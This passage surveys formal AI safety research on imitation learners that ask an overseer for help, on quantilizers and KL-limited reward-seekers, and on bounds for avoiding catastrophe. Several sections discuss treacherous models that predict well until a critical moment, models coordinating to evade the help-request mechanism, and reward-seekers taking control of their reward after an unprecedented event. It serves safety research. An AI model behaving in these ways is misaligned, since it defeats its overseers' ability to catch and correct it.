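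A small α avoids this outcome but raises the limit on requests. S contains 1/α³ and 1/w, so if α is a fixed fraction of w, S grows with the fourth power of 1/w. Under a prior that halves the weight for every extra bit, an overseer whose policy takes ten more bits to describe has a limit about 10^12 times as high. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and do not know whether a better proof could remove it.

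They suggest raising w through an initial period of training by the overseer, as with the 2020 agent. If half the models confidently predict the wrong action at each step, the true policy's weight roughly doubles each time. In the worst case, though, each false model disagrees with the true one at a different step. The overseer's actions then eliminate the false models one at a time, so w barely rises.

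Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, used a similar case in the debate to argue that no algorithm could avoid making many requests. Suppose there are N hypotheses about the overseer, one of them true, and N dangerous decisions. On all but one of the decisions, a single false hypothesis disagrees with all the others. On the remaining decision, all the false hypotheses agree on a catastrophic action and only the true one disagrees. The agent sees N − 1 hypotheses against one every time, so it can't tell which decision is the catastrophic one and has to ask on all of them. The number of requests then grows with 1/w, and Christiano thought w was probably below 2^(−10^14).

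Cohen conceded the point about the worst case but called the situation "pretty preposterous" in the real world. A typical observation, such as a paragraph of text, would refute at least half of the models that start with more weight than the true one. The number of requests would then grow with the logarithm of 1/w, at least at first. If w is 2^−100, that means about 100 requests instead of 2^100. Christiano answered that if safety in practice relies on this faster learning, someone needs to prove a theorem about it. Cohen agreed, but thought it might be hard to do without assuming the conclusion.

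### Models that err on purpose

The title of Cohen's post refers to a worry about machine learning in general. A training process selects a model for its good predictions, but the model may contain a program that pursues a goal of its own, called a mesa-optimizer. Such a program could predict well for as long as that kept it in use, then make a harmful prediction at a critical moment. The inner alignment problem is how to keep a trained model from pursuing such a goal. If even one model on the imitator's shortlist still predicts the overseer correctly, it will disagree with the harmful prediction, and the imitator will ask for help instead of acting.

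Cohen accepted that after the early, fast phase of learning, the number of requests might depend on how much prior weight such treacherous models have compared with honest ones. Christiano thought this ratio could ruin the approach. If a model takes a trillion bits to describe, an honest one could easily need 100 bits more than a treacherous one, which would make the ratio 2^100.

Cohen expected honest models to be simpler, since a treacherous model has to compute the truth and also when to depart from it. Christiano replied that part of a program can take more bits to describe than the whole program, because a short program can generate a longer one and run it. A short treacherous model might therefore derive an accurate model of a human that would take many more bits to write down directly.

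Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about when treacherous models would err. Cohen argued that they would tend to err at the same few important moments, so one request to the overseer would expose many of them. He said they could use up the overseer's time by spreading their errors out, but no single model would gain from doing its share. Christiano objected that competent models would avoid erring when the agent is almost certain to ask the overseer, and would look for other moments. Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", suggested that the models might cooperate by waiting until the true model had dropped off the list. Cohen again answered that this would not happen with a low enough α.

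In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy sketched a rule that needs fewer requests to the overseer. It assumes that designers know an upper limit ε on the total prior weight of treacherous models and a lower limit δ on the weight of the true one. With two possible actions, the agent acts if the weight behind one exceeds the weight behind the other by more than ε, because treacherous models could not account for a gap that large. It also acts if all the remaining models agree, and otherwise asks the overseer.

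For overseers who never act at random, this takes about log(1/ε) + ε/δ requests. With an ε of 1 per cent and a δ of 0.1 per cent, the total would be in the tens. Christiano agreed that this settled the number of requests for such overseers, but thought ε/δ had a significant probability of being 2^100 or more. So even under the better rule, the number of requests depends on the true overseer's initial weight.

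### Imperfect models and neural networks

The theorems require one of the imitator's models to match the overseer exactly. Cohen and colleagues admit that a computational model will always differ somewhat from a real person. They find it plausible that an imitator would still be safe if its best approximation of the overseer rarely caused bad events, but they did not prove it. The assumption is easier to meet for an imitator than for a reward-seeker, because the imitator has to model only the overseer, while the reward-seeker has to model the whole world, including the computer it runs on.

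Abram Demski reviewed the idea in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (abramdemski, 2021) and doubted that any realistic model would stay on the list. Cohen replied that the honest models need only avoid falling far behind the treacherous ones in weight. Demski doubted even that, and gave the example of an imitator learning about a woman called Sally. One honest model includes her opinions about flowers, and a treacherous one includes her opinions about butter. If butter becomes important in Sally's life for a while, the honest model's weight falls, and it may drop off the list permanently.

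Hubinger first objected that the paper had assumed away the inner alignment problem by making the learner a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah replied that Bayesian updating represents the training process, which could select a treacherous model if the algorithm did not prevent it. Hubinger withdrew the objection but kept a narrower one about gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. Gradient descent adjusts a single model step by step and ends with whichever good predictor is easiest to reach. It doesn't keep a ranked list of models, which could include an honest one below the top.

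Kosoy suggested training many networks from different random starting points and checking whether they agree. Hubinger and another commenter, Vlad Mikulik, warned that networks from the same training process tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right. Cohen accepted this and claimed a solution only "in theory (i.e. for idealized Bayesian reasoning)".

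Demski also objected that comparing 100 networks takes 100 times as much computation as running one. Cohen argued that an ideal learner has to consider many hypotheses anyway to find the best, so it might as well keep the runners-up. Demski answered that this does not help in deep learning, where training produces no independent runners-up.

### Requests at the wrong moment

A request can itself be dangerous. Demski gave the example of a self-driving car that hands over control in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. Treacherous models could deliberately cause this by disagreeing, which triggers a request. Cohen replied that a request does no extra harm, because the imitator copies whatever the overseer would do when called. If a person who took over at the last second would crash, the imitator would crash without asking. Designers could keep the car from learning such behaviour by having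 it predict its requests a few steps ahead and warn the driver.

Demski thought the driver would then have to stay ready forever. A person who has been driving all along also reacts differently from one who was sipping a drink when the request came, so the overseer's behaviour depends on who chose the earlier actions. This violates the fairness condition that the theorems about events assume. Kosoy raised the related problem that a treacherous model might exploit the physical difference between a person taking an action and a machine taking the same action.

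### No better than the overseer

Adam Shimi, another commenter, argued that an imitator cannot do much better than the person it imitates, so developers would have a strong incentive to abandon it if other methods did better. One proposed remedy, iterated distillation and amplification, repeatedly trains a new imitator to copy a person who has help from earlier imitators. Shimi worried that errors would build up over the rounds. Cohen thought the bounds could be chained but would "definitely grow". Kosoy thought a more cautious setting would be enough, with limited drawbacks. Another option is to use the imitator as the base policy for a reward-seeking agent.

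## Proofs about holding an agent close to the overseer's policy

An imitator can at best match its overseer. Designers who want more reward than that can let an agent pursue reward while holding its policy close to the overseer's. Developers of language models commonly do something similar when they train a model for reward but penalise it for moving away from a base policy that imitates human text. The protection this gives depends on how closeness is measured and on whether the base policy is the overseer's real policy or a learned imitation of it.

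### Choosing at random from the overseer's best actions

Suppose first that the designers know the overseer's policy exactly, so they can compute the probability p(a) of every action a. For this case, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent called a quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. The designers choose a fraction q, and the agent does the following:

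1. It ranks the actions by expected reward.
2. Starting from the top, it collects actions until their combined probability under the overseer's policy reaches q.
3. It picks one of the collected actions at random, in proportion to p(a).

Suppose the human cleaner has 1,000 equally likely routes through the building, and the robot earns reward for the area it mops. With q at 0.01, the robot picks at random from the ten routes that cover the most floor. Following one of these ten routes pulls out a cable behind the server racks. The cleaner takes that route one night in a thousand, and the robot takes it one night in ten. A robot that maximised reward would take it every night if it covered the most floor.

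The robot does this harm 100 times as often as the cleaner, and no harm can increase by a larger factor. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, in any unit, as long as it is never negative. The quantilizer takes each collected action with a probability of at most p(a)/q and never takes the others. Its expected harm is therefore

sum of P(a) × c(a) ≤ sum of (p(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × the overseer's expected harm

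where P(a) is the quantilizer's own probability of taking a. The designers don't need to know c, because the inequality holds for every possible c.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee earns more expected reward. Suppose a rule gave some action a probability above p(a)/q. If that action were the only harmful one, the rule's expected harm would be more than 1/q times the overseer's. So any rule with the guarantee must keep every action's probability at or below p(a)/q. A quantilizer earns the most expected reward possible under these caps because it gives the highest-ranked actions their maximum probability first, until the probabilities sum to 1.

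A simpler rule, best-of-n, draws n actions from the overseer's policy and takes the one with the highest expected reward. It can take an action a only if a is among the n draws, so it takes a with probability at most n times p(a). Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit on harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

The guarantee also limits the risk that an agent builds an unrestrained successor. An agent told to find any good enough plan might do this, because building a reward-maximiser is an effective way to get good results. A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to do so as the overseer is.

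### How to set q

A smaller q brings more reward and permits more harm. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, splits the true value of an action into the reward the designers wrote down and a hidden part they left out. If the hidden part is never positive, and the overseer's expected hidden loss is at most k, then the quantilizer's true value is at least

(expected reward of the top fraction q) − k/q

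Suppose the reward for the cleaner's routes is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and k is 0.01. The top fraction q of routes then has an average reward of 1 − q/2. Setting q to 1, which is pure imitation, guarantees a true value of at least 0.49. Setting q to 0.1 guarantees 0.85, and the best setting, about 0.14, guarantees 0.86. At q = 0.01 the guarantee falls just below zero, because the possible hidden loss has grown to 1 while the average reward has hardly improved.

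Other assumptions favour other rules. If hidden losses cannot exceed some fixed limit, Carey shows that the designers might as well maximise reward or imitate, depending on the size of that limit. If hidden gains and hidden losses can both be unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. For example, the cleaner's slower routes may pass the kitchen, where someone sometimes leaves the oven on. A quantilizer drops these routes because they cover less floor, and the limit on harm does not count the fires that the cleaner would have prevented. Carey thinks unlimited gains and losses are the right assumption for a fully general, autonomous task, since ordinary actions can have large and complicated consequences.

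### Many decisions in a row

The factor 1/q applies to one choice. If an agent quantilizes each decision separately, the factors multiply. With q at 0.01, a particular sequence of five actions can become 100^5, or ten billion, times as likely, which is more than enough to make a one-in-a-billion disaster certain.

Even a mild q gives no protection over a long enough run. Suppose an agent buys or sells one share every minute, and the overseer's policy gives each option a probability of one half. With q at 0.5, the agent can choose freely every time. After a million minutes, its trades can encode any million-bit message, including a harmful program that another computer reads and runs. The overseer would have made exactly those trades with probability 2^−1,000,000.

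To keep the guarantee, the agent has to treat its whole lifetime as a single choice and quantilize over complete policies. Ranking complete policies is much harder than ranking candidates for the next action.

### A one-in-a-billion harm under a KL limit

A KL limit bounds the average logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probabilities and the overseer's, whereas a quantilizer caps every ratio. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues apply the KL limit to the agent's whole remaining lifetime. They measure the divergence for the sequence of observations that makes it largest, so the agent has to stay close to the base policy whatever it sees.

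If some harm has a probability of one in a billion over the overseer's lifetime, a lifetime quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise that probability to at most 100 × 10^−9, or one in ten million.

Under a KL limit, let x be the probability that the agent causes the harm. The cheapest way to reach x is to behave exactly as the overseer would in all other respects, which costs

x × ln(x / 10^−9) + (1 − x) × ln((1 − x) / (1 − 10^−9))

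With x at 0.516, the first term is 10.35 and the second is −0.35, which add up to 10.0. A lifetime budget of 10 nats therefore allows the harm to happen with a probability of about 52 per cent. The probability is this high because even making the harm certain would take only about 21 nats, the natural logarithm of a billion.

This figure is an upper bound, and the agent has a reason to reach it only if the harmful plan earns more reward than anything else it could do. If a less unusual plan earned nearly as much, a reward-maximiser would use its allowed deviation on that plan instead. But designers impose a limit because they suspect that the highest rewards come from plans they would not want.

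A tight enough KL limit could match the quantilizer's guarantee. But keeping the harm at one in ten million would require a lifetime budget below 4 × 10^−7 nats. An agent with such a small budget would be almost indistinguishable from its overseer and could hardly earn any extra reward.

### Rewards without an upper limit

If rewards have no upper limit, even a tiny KL budget can fail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split reward into true utility plus an error and studied the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

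Suppose that under the base policy, the chance of a reward above t is 1/t² for large t. A reward above a million then has a chance of one in 10^12. An agent that raises this chance to 1 in 100,000 adds at least about 10 to its expected reward, with a KL divergence from the base policy of about 0.00015 nats. If it instead aims for a reward above a billion with a chance of 1 in 100 million, it gains at least as much, and the KL divergence falls to about 2 × 10^−7 nats. By aiming for larger rewards with smaller probabilities, the agent can raise its expected reward without limit while its KL divergence shrinks towards zero. If the extreme rewards come from the error, true utility stays about the same as under the base policy.

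Kwa and colleagues found that this depends on how heavy the tails are. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility itself is light-tailed and has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty leads to ever higher true utility. The two open-source reward models they examined looked light-tailed, though they think the errors are probably not independent of utility. Designers can also rule out this failure by capping the reward. But a cap does not affect the one-in-a-billion calculation, which requires only that a harmful plan earn the maximum available reward.

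Stricter measures than KL exist between the two extremes. The Rényi divergence of order r is

D_r = 1/(r − 1) × ln(sum over actions of p × (P/p)^r)

The Rényi divergence of order r approaches the KL divergence as r falls to 1. A higher order gives more weight to actions that the agent has made much more likely. As r goes to infinity, the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio between the agent's probability for an action and the overseer's, which a quantilizer keeps at or below ln(1/q). *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a Rényi limit keeps expected reward finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards for which a KL limit can fail. It also shows that best-of-n stays under control in these cases.

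### Why total variation is worse

Another common measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. A change from 0 to 1 per cent counts the same as a change from 50 to 51 per cent. If the cleaner never unplugs a server, a finite KL limit forbids the robot from doing so, but a total variation limit of 0.01 allows it with a probability of up to 1 per cent.

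Cohen and colleagues proved that if an agent under such a limit makes any action more likely than the base policy does, that action is optimal for the reward. Suppose the agent had instead raised the probability of an action that is not optimal. It could then earn more reward, without increasing the distance, by moving a little of that probability to an optimal action, so its policy could not have been the best one within the limit. The result holds even when the base policy is a perfect copy of a trustworthy overseer. This is a problem when designers impose the limit because they do not want fully optimal behaviour.

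To compare the measures fairly, each limit can be set just loose enough to permit a quantilizer with q at 0.01. The overseer's own probability of harm is again one in a billion:

| Quantity under limit | Limit | Highest probability of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio of probabilities | 100 | 0.00001 per cent |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 4.6 nats | 0.03 per cent |
| KL divergence | 4.6 nats | 25 per cent |
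| Total variation distance | 0.99 | 99 per cent |

All four limits permit the same improvement over the overseer, but the harm they allow differs by a factor of nearly ten million.

### Close to the imitation but far from the human

In practice, nobody can write down a person's policy, so the designers have to train an imitation of it and use that as the base policy, which adds another problem.

Suppose the human cleaner never unplugs a server, and the imitation gives that action a probability of 0.001. The imitation is excellent by the usual measure, since KL(cleaner‖imitation) is only about 0.001 nats. A robot that behaves exactly like the imitation has a KL divergence of zero from it. But KL(robot‖cleaner) is infinite, because the robot sometimes unplugs a server and the cleaner never does. Keeping the robot close to a good imitation therefore doesn't guarantee that KL(robot‖cleaner) is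 small.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Training an imitation makes KL(human‖imitation) small, which penalises the imitation heavily for ruling out things the human does but very little for allowing things the human never does. An agent seeking reward can then amplify the small probabilities left on those actions. If it raises the chance of unplugging a server from 0.001 to certainty, its KL divergence from the imitation is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

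### After an unprecedented event

Some imitations of the overseer give such behaviour more probability than others. Cohen and colleagues studied the ideal case, in which the base policy is Solomonoff's Bayes mixture over every program that could describe the overseer, trained on a record of the overseer's actions. They proved that after a simple unprecedented event, an agent can switch to almost any simple goal without diverging much from the base policy.

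Let U be the function that turns the agent's record into a total reward, and let E be an event that has just happened for the first time. Choose any target value below the best achievable, as the agent's own world-model predicts it. Then some policy exceeds the target, and for the rest of the agent's life its divergence from the mixture is below

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(u) + d bits

or about 0.69Δ nats. The constant d covers the code for a planning search, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements. The number u tells the search when to stop. It equals the target value multiplied by the probability that the mixture had given to the record so far. The target can be adjusted slightly to make u a simple number, at the price of ending up a little further from the optimum.

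The proof uses modified copies, like the proofs about the 2020 agent and Golden Handcuffs:

1. Write a program that searches for a policy whose value exceeds the target. Call the policy it finds π*.
2. For every overseer-model, make a copy that behaves identically until E happens and then follows π*. The copy's program is at most Δ bits longer than the original's, so its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times as large.
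3. As in the earlier proofs, data from before E cannot change the ratio between a copy's weight and its original's. When E happens, the copies together therefore still hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.
4. From then on, the mixture gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that π* gives it. The ratio between the two is never above 2^Δ, so the KL divergence of π* from the mixture is at most Δ bits.

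Here, versions of the overseer who start to chase reward after a new event allow the agent to do the same, whereas in the earlier proofs, versions of the world that turned bad after a new event made the agent cautious.

The switch counts against the agent only once. After the agent's first few reward-seeking actions, the mixture shifts weight towards the copies that predicted them, so it predicts more such actions. The bound therefore doesn't depend on how long the agent continues. It also doesn't depend on the overseer's real behaviour, so it holds even if the cleaner would never act this way.

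The agent can also save its whole budget until E happens by behaving like the mixture before then. Suppose Δ is 100 bits, so the switch uses at most 69 nats. If the designers allow an average of 0.001 nats per step, the total budget reaches 69 nats after about 69,000 steps, or less than two hours at ten steps a second.

The theorem shows only that a policy with nearly maximal reward exists within the budget. To conclude that the agent would be dangerous, Cohen and colleagues also assume that it can find such policies, and that near-maximal reward requires something unsafe, such as taking control of the reward and keeping people from interfering. They consider this assumption fairly plausible for agents acting in the real world. A reward-maximiser within the budget would then choose an unsafe policy, unless it lost too much reward by waiting for the event.

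Quantilization has the same weakness in a milder form. If the mixture gives some reward-seeking plan a probability of 2^−20 after E, an agent with a KL budget of 14 nats can follow the plan with certainty, while a quantilizer with q at 0.01 can follow it with a probability of at most about 1 in 10,000. But that limit is a multiple of the imitation's probability of following the plan, and the human's own probability may be zero.

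### More training data

More data about the overseer helps in one way if the designers want to safely allow a larger budget. As the record grows, most of the simple events have already happened, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe and K(E) rises. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new event in a person's last month of life with the simplest in their second month.

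They proved that this rise is extremely slow. As t increases, the complexity of the simplest event that has not happened by step t but will happen later grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof needs only events of the form "it is now step T". Describing such an event takes about as many bits as describing the number T, and however large t is, some larger number has a very short description. For example, 10^(10^10) takes only a few symbols to write.

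A real agent may stop running long before it reaches such a step, so the theorem exaggerates the problem in practice. But more data helps very slowly even on a realistic timescale. If the agent runs for as long again as the training record lasted, it must reach a step whose number is a power of two. To describe the step 2^n, a program only has to specify n, which takes roughly log₂ log₂ t bits plus some overhead for a record of t steps. This is about 4.3 bits for a record of a million steps and 5.3 bits for a record of 10^12 steps. Squaring the amount of data adds about one bit, which raises the penalty for the switch by about 0.69 nats.

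Other new events may be just as easy to describe. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite their developers' enormous datasets. They conclude that designers who need a base policy to restrain an agent should not try to approximate ideal Bayesian imitation.

### A pessimistic imitator as the base policy

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayes mixture with the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. As long as the true overseer is on its shortlist, that imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the overseer does.

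The proof that this repairs the KL limit takes one line. Let π be the agent's policy, ν the pessimistic imitator and μ the overseer. Since ν(a) ≤ μ(a) for every action a,

KL(π‖ν) = sum of π(a) × log(π(a)/ν(a)) ≥ sum of π(a) × log(π(a)/μ(a)) = KL(π‖μ)

So any policy within a given budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the real overseer, even if the designers don't know the overseer's policy exactly. A low enough threshold for the shortlist makes it very likely that the overseer's policy stays on the shortlist throughout, as Cohen and colleagues showed for the imitator itself.

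In the earlier example of a robot with two models of the cleaner, the Bayes mixture gives unplugging a server a probability of 0.06, so the robot can do it with certainty at a divergence of 2.8 nats. The pessimistic imitator gives it a probability of zero, so no finite limit on divergence allows it. However, ordinary work also diverges more from the pessimistic imitator. If model A is the true one, mopping with certainty diverges by 0.69 nats from the imitator but only 0.36 from the real cleaner.

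The modified copies in the theorem's proof are not a problem for this imitator. After an unprecedented event, some of them may be on the shortlist and predict reward-seeking. But the true model of the overseer is also on the list, and the imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any listed model assigns to it. The copies can only increase disagreement, which makes the imitator less likely to act.

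A limit on how far the agent can depart from the pessimistic imitator is therefore the cautious kind of bound, which Cohen and colleagues also call "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The repair removes only the error from learning the base policy. Even with a KL budget of 10 nats around the real overseer, a harm that the overseer would cause with probability one in a billion could happen about half the time. The budget firmly rules out only things the overseer would never do. Designers could get stronger protection by quantilizing the pessimistic imitator. If the agent's probability for each action is at most 1/q times the imitator's, it is also at most 1/q times the overseer's.

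### Declining to act

The imitator asks for help with probability θ, so an agent that always picks an action must differ from the imitator whenever θ is above zero. The smallest possible KL divergence between the agent and the imitator is then −ln(1 − θ) nats per step.

In the example θ is 0.2, so each step the agent takes without help uses at least 0.22 nats, and a budget of 10 nats allows at most 44 such steps. If the shortlisted models disagree completely, the lowest probability for every action is zero and no action fits within any budget. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act. The designers can count an interrupted run as worth nothing, which encourages the agent to act whenever its budget permits. If a human overseer is available, the agent should ask for help instead of stopping.

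How often this happens depends on how fast θ falls. The theorem about the imitator allows θ to be 1/√t at step t, in which case acting alone for a million steps would use at least about 2,000 nats. An agent with a lifetime limit of 10 nats would have to pass nearly all of the imitator's roughly 2,000 requests to the overseer. So a reward-seeker under a tight limit saves the overseer little work compared with the imitator alone, although it can earn more reward on the steps it takes itself.

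### Ideal learners and neural networks

The argument that closeness to the imitation does not imply closeness to the human applies to neural networks, because it assumes nothing about how the imitation works. Developers train language models to minimise KL(data‖model), the same direction as in the cleaner example. Giving a probability of 0.001 to something people never do adds only about 0.001 nats to a model's training loss, so a low training loss is weak evidence that the model assigns no such probabilities.

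The theorem about unprecedented events is harder to transfer to neural networks. Its proof needs a mixture that contains a modified copy of every overseer-model, and the copies' share must never fall below 2^−Δ. A neural network has no list of models or fixed prior, so nothing guarantees that share. In a new situation, the network may give reward-seeking behaviour a much lower or much higher probability than the ideal mixture would. The constant d and the description lengths also depend on the choice of programming language, so the theorem does not give a safe budget in nats for any actual model.

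Cohen and colleagues give two reasons to take the theorem seriously anyway. One is an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalise well because they approximate the preference for short programs. The other is that Solomonoff's method is an ideal of careful, open-minded prediction, so its failure suggests that systems closer to the ideal may fail in the same way. On this view the danger grows as imitators improve, because a better predictor's probabilities more accurately reflect what it cannot rule out in a new situation.

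The argument combines several claims, some easier to test than others. One is that an imitator must leave some probability for behaviour it cannot rule out, especially simple behaviour in new situations. Another is that a reward-seeker can exploit this. Cohen and colleagues found evidence for both when they trained a language model for reward under a KL limit. They did not confirm another claim the theorem needs, that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because they are nearly optimal.

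The proposed repair has less practical support than the warning. The pessimistic imitator is intractable to compute, and as of 2025 nobody had trained a leading language model to approximate one. An ensemble of networks could stand in for the shortlist. The base policy would then assign each action the lowest probability that any network assigns it. The one-line proof would still apply if, for every action, at least one network assigned a probability no higher than the real overseer's. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses about the overseer.

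## Proofs that count mistakes and requests for help

The guarantees for Mentee and the 2020 pessimistic agent hold only in the limit. A finite-time guarantee bounds what can go wrong in the first T steps, so designers can work out whether the risk of a run is acceptable. It has to bound both the regret and the number of requests for help, because either is easy to keep at zero on its own. For example, an agent that always asks has no regret relative to its overseer.

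Ebtekar and Cohen's bounds for Golden Handcuffs are finite-time guarantees, but they don't include the reward an agent loses by falling into a trap. Kosoy, as well as Plaut and colleagues, proved bounds that include this loss, but their proofs require other assumptions.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues define the payoff of a step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is then the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. Even when the average payoff is high, catastrophe can still be likely over a long run. With a payoff of 0.999 at every step, the chance of avoiding it is 37 per cent over 1,000 steps and about 1 in 22,000 over 10,000.

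The usual standard, under which regret only has to grow more slowly than T, is therefore much too weak. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to shrink towards zero as T grows. The designers fix T in advance, and the algorithm is more careful in longer runs, so this requirement does not mean that the danger fades during a run.

Regret here compares the agent's chance of survival with the overseer's. An early version of the paper uses the difference between the two probabilities. In the 2025 ICML conference version, Plaut and colleagues use the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities, which matters when the overseer is also likely to fail. If the overseer has a 1 per cent chance of surviving and the agent has a 0.01 per cent chance, the plain difference is below 0.01, although the agent is a hundred times less likely to survive.

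The agent never sees the payoffs, since in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the overseer's answers. To apply an answer to more than one situation, it relies on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Describe each situation by n numbers, so that any two situations have a distance between them. Let μ(x, a) be the payoff of action a in situation x, and let m(x) be the overseer's choice there. Then for any other situation x′,

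|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

where L is a constant. So if the agent copies what the overseer did in a similar situation, the extra risk is at most L times the distance.

### Why a few requests are not enough

Even with this assumption, an agent that asks at a vanishing share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that its overseer would certainly avoid. Plaut and colleagues prove this with a world in which each situation is a random number between 0 and 1. They divide this range into equal sections and toss a coin for each section to decide which of two actions is safe there. The other action is slightly dangerous, and the danger is greatest in the middle of the section. Both actions are safe at the borders, so the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. Because each section has its own coin toss, the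 agent can't use an answer from one section to learn which action is safe in another.

Suppose L is 1 and the agent makes 1,000 requests in a million steps, in a world with 10,000 sections. It has no answer for at least nine sections in ten and can only guess in those, so it takes the dangerous action on about 450,000 of the steps. The action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each time. The agent's chance of surviving the whole run is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, while the overseer's is 100 per cent.

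There must be many more sections than requests, but far fewer sections than steps, because narrower sections make each mistake milder. With a million sections, an agent that was wrong every time would still have about a 78 per cent chance of survival. If the number of requests grows more slowly than T, a suitable number of sections always exists, and the agent's chance of survival tends to zero as T grows. The result holds even if the agent knows L and every situation in advance.

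### Overseers simple enough to learn

The coin tosses make the overseer's policy arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. They measure the simplicity of the class by its VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of choices. Suppose the human cleaner vacuums when the dust is below some level and mops when it is above. The class of all such policies has a VC dimension of 1, because no policy in it mops the less dusty of two floors and vacuums the dustier one. In the world of coin tosses, the VC dimension equals the number of sections.

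The situations must also not be too concentrated, so no set of them can be more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under some fixed distribution. Without this condition, an adversary could keep choosing dust levels close to the cleaner's threshold, where the robot is still unsure. The alternative is to assume a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner even if the learner is told the right answer after every guess.

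The algorithm gives a weight to each policy in the class, or in a finite set that approximates it. At each step it does the following:

1. It picks a policy at random according to the weights and notes the action this policy proposes.
2. It looks up the nearest earlier situation in which the overseer, when asked, chose that same action. If the distance is above a threshold, it asks the overseer.
3. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

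The agent also asks for help at random with a small fixed probability, and uses the answers to reduce the weights of policies that were wrong. The weights limit the number of mistakes and the threshold limits the danger of each, so the total extra danger is at most the product of these two limits.

When each situation is described by n numbers, the regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), ignoring logarithmic factors, and the number of requests for help grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For n = 1 and a million steps, these terms are 0.01 and 100,000. A 2026 journal paper by Plaut and colleagues uses a more general proof and different settings, which give terms of about 0.03 and 32,000.

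These figures leave out unknown constants, but an appendix to the earlier paper gives a bound without any. It covers situations described by a single number, with an overseer whose choice of action rarely changes as that number increases. The algorithm divides the number's range into short intervals and asks for help once in each. If it has used an interval often, it halves the interval and asks again. For the dust example, with L at 1, dust levels between 0 and 1, and a million steps, one choice of settings guarantees at most 50,000 requests and at most 4 percentage points of extra risk. The bound holds regardless of how the situations arise.

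### From survival to reward

An agent can avoid catastrophe without being useful, and the 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn nearly as much reward as its overseer in a world with traps. The journal paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, shows that it can under similar assumptions. Plaut and colleagues compare the rewards the agent and the overseer would earn if each started from the same state and ran separately for T steps. If the overseer ends up in heaven and the agent in hell, the agent's regret is T − 1. Local generalization now applies to where an action leads. If the agent copies the overseer's action from a state at distance d, the probability of any set of next states differs by at most L × d from what it would be if the overseer acted in the agent's current state.

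The proof has three steps, each of which converts a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem. Suppose the cleaning robot's state is its position along a corridor, from 0 to 1, and it can mop or vacuum. The overseer mops everywhere except at one spot, whose location the robot doesn't know. L is 1 and the run lasts a million steps. Under the paper's settings, the robot asks for help at random on 3.2 per cent of steps and has a distance threshold of 0.001.

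A learner that was told the right action after every step would mop at the special spot only once. The robot is told at only 3.2 per cent of steps, so on average it makes this mistake about 32 times before a random request corrects it. In general, if a learner makes R mistakes in k steps when told the right action after every step, then asking at random k times in T steps leads to at most R × T/k mistakes.

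**From mistakes to catastrophes.** The robot mops without asking only if the overseer has mopped within 0.001 of its position. Each mistake therefore changes the probability of ending up in any set of states by at most 0.001, so 32 mistakes change it by at most 0.032.

**From catastrophes to reward.** The agent never sees payoffs, so it behaves the same whatever counts as a catastrophe. The bound of 0.032 holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, including "ending up somewhere the overseer would not have been". So at any step, the robot's chance of being in a given set of states is within 0.032 of the overseer's. If rewards are between 0 and 1, being in worse states lowers the robot's reward by at most 0.032 per step, or 32,000 over the run. The mistakes themselves lower it by at most 32 more.

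The robot asks for help at random about 32,000 times and at most about 2,000 more times because of the distance threshold, so it acts alone at more than 96 per cent of steps. It collects nearly as much reward as the overseer, and its risk of falling into a trap is at most 3.2 percentage points higher than the overseer's.

The final theorem limits both regret and requests for help to roughly T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), multiplied by factors for L, the complexity of the policy class and the spread of the situations. Plaut and colleagues believe it is the first such guarantee for worlds with traps and infinitely many states. However, the algorithm does not use rewards. It earns a high reward only because it ends up acting like an overseer who earns one, and it has no way to improve on a mediocre overseer.

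### The cost of each extra dimension

The corridor needs only one number to describe a state. The bound deteriorates quickly when a state needs more:

| Numbers per state (n) | Bound on lost reward after a million steps | Steps until the average loss is below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10^4 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10^6 |
| 10 | 530,000 | 10^22 |
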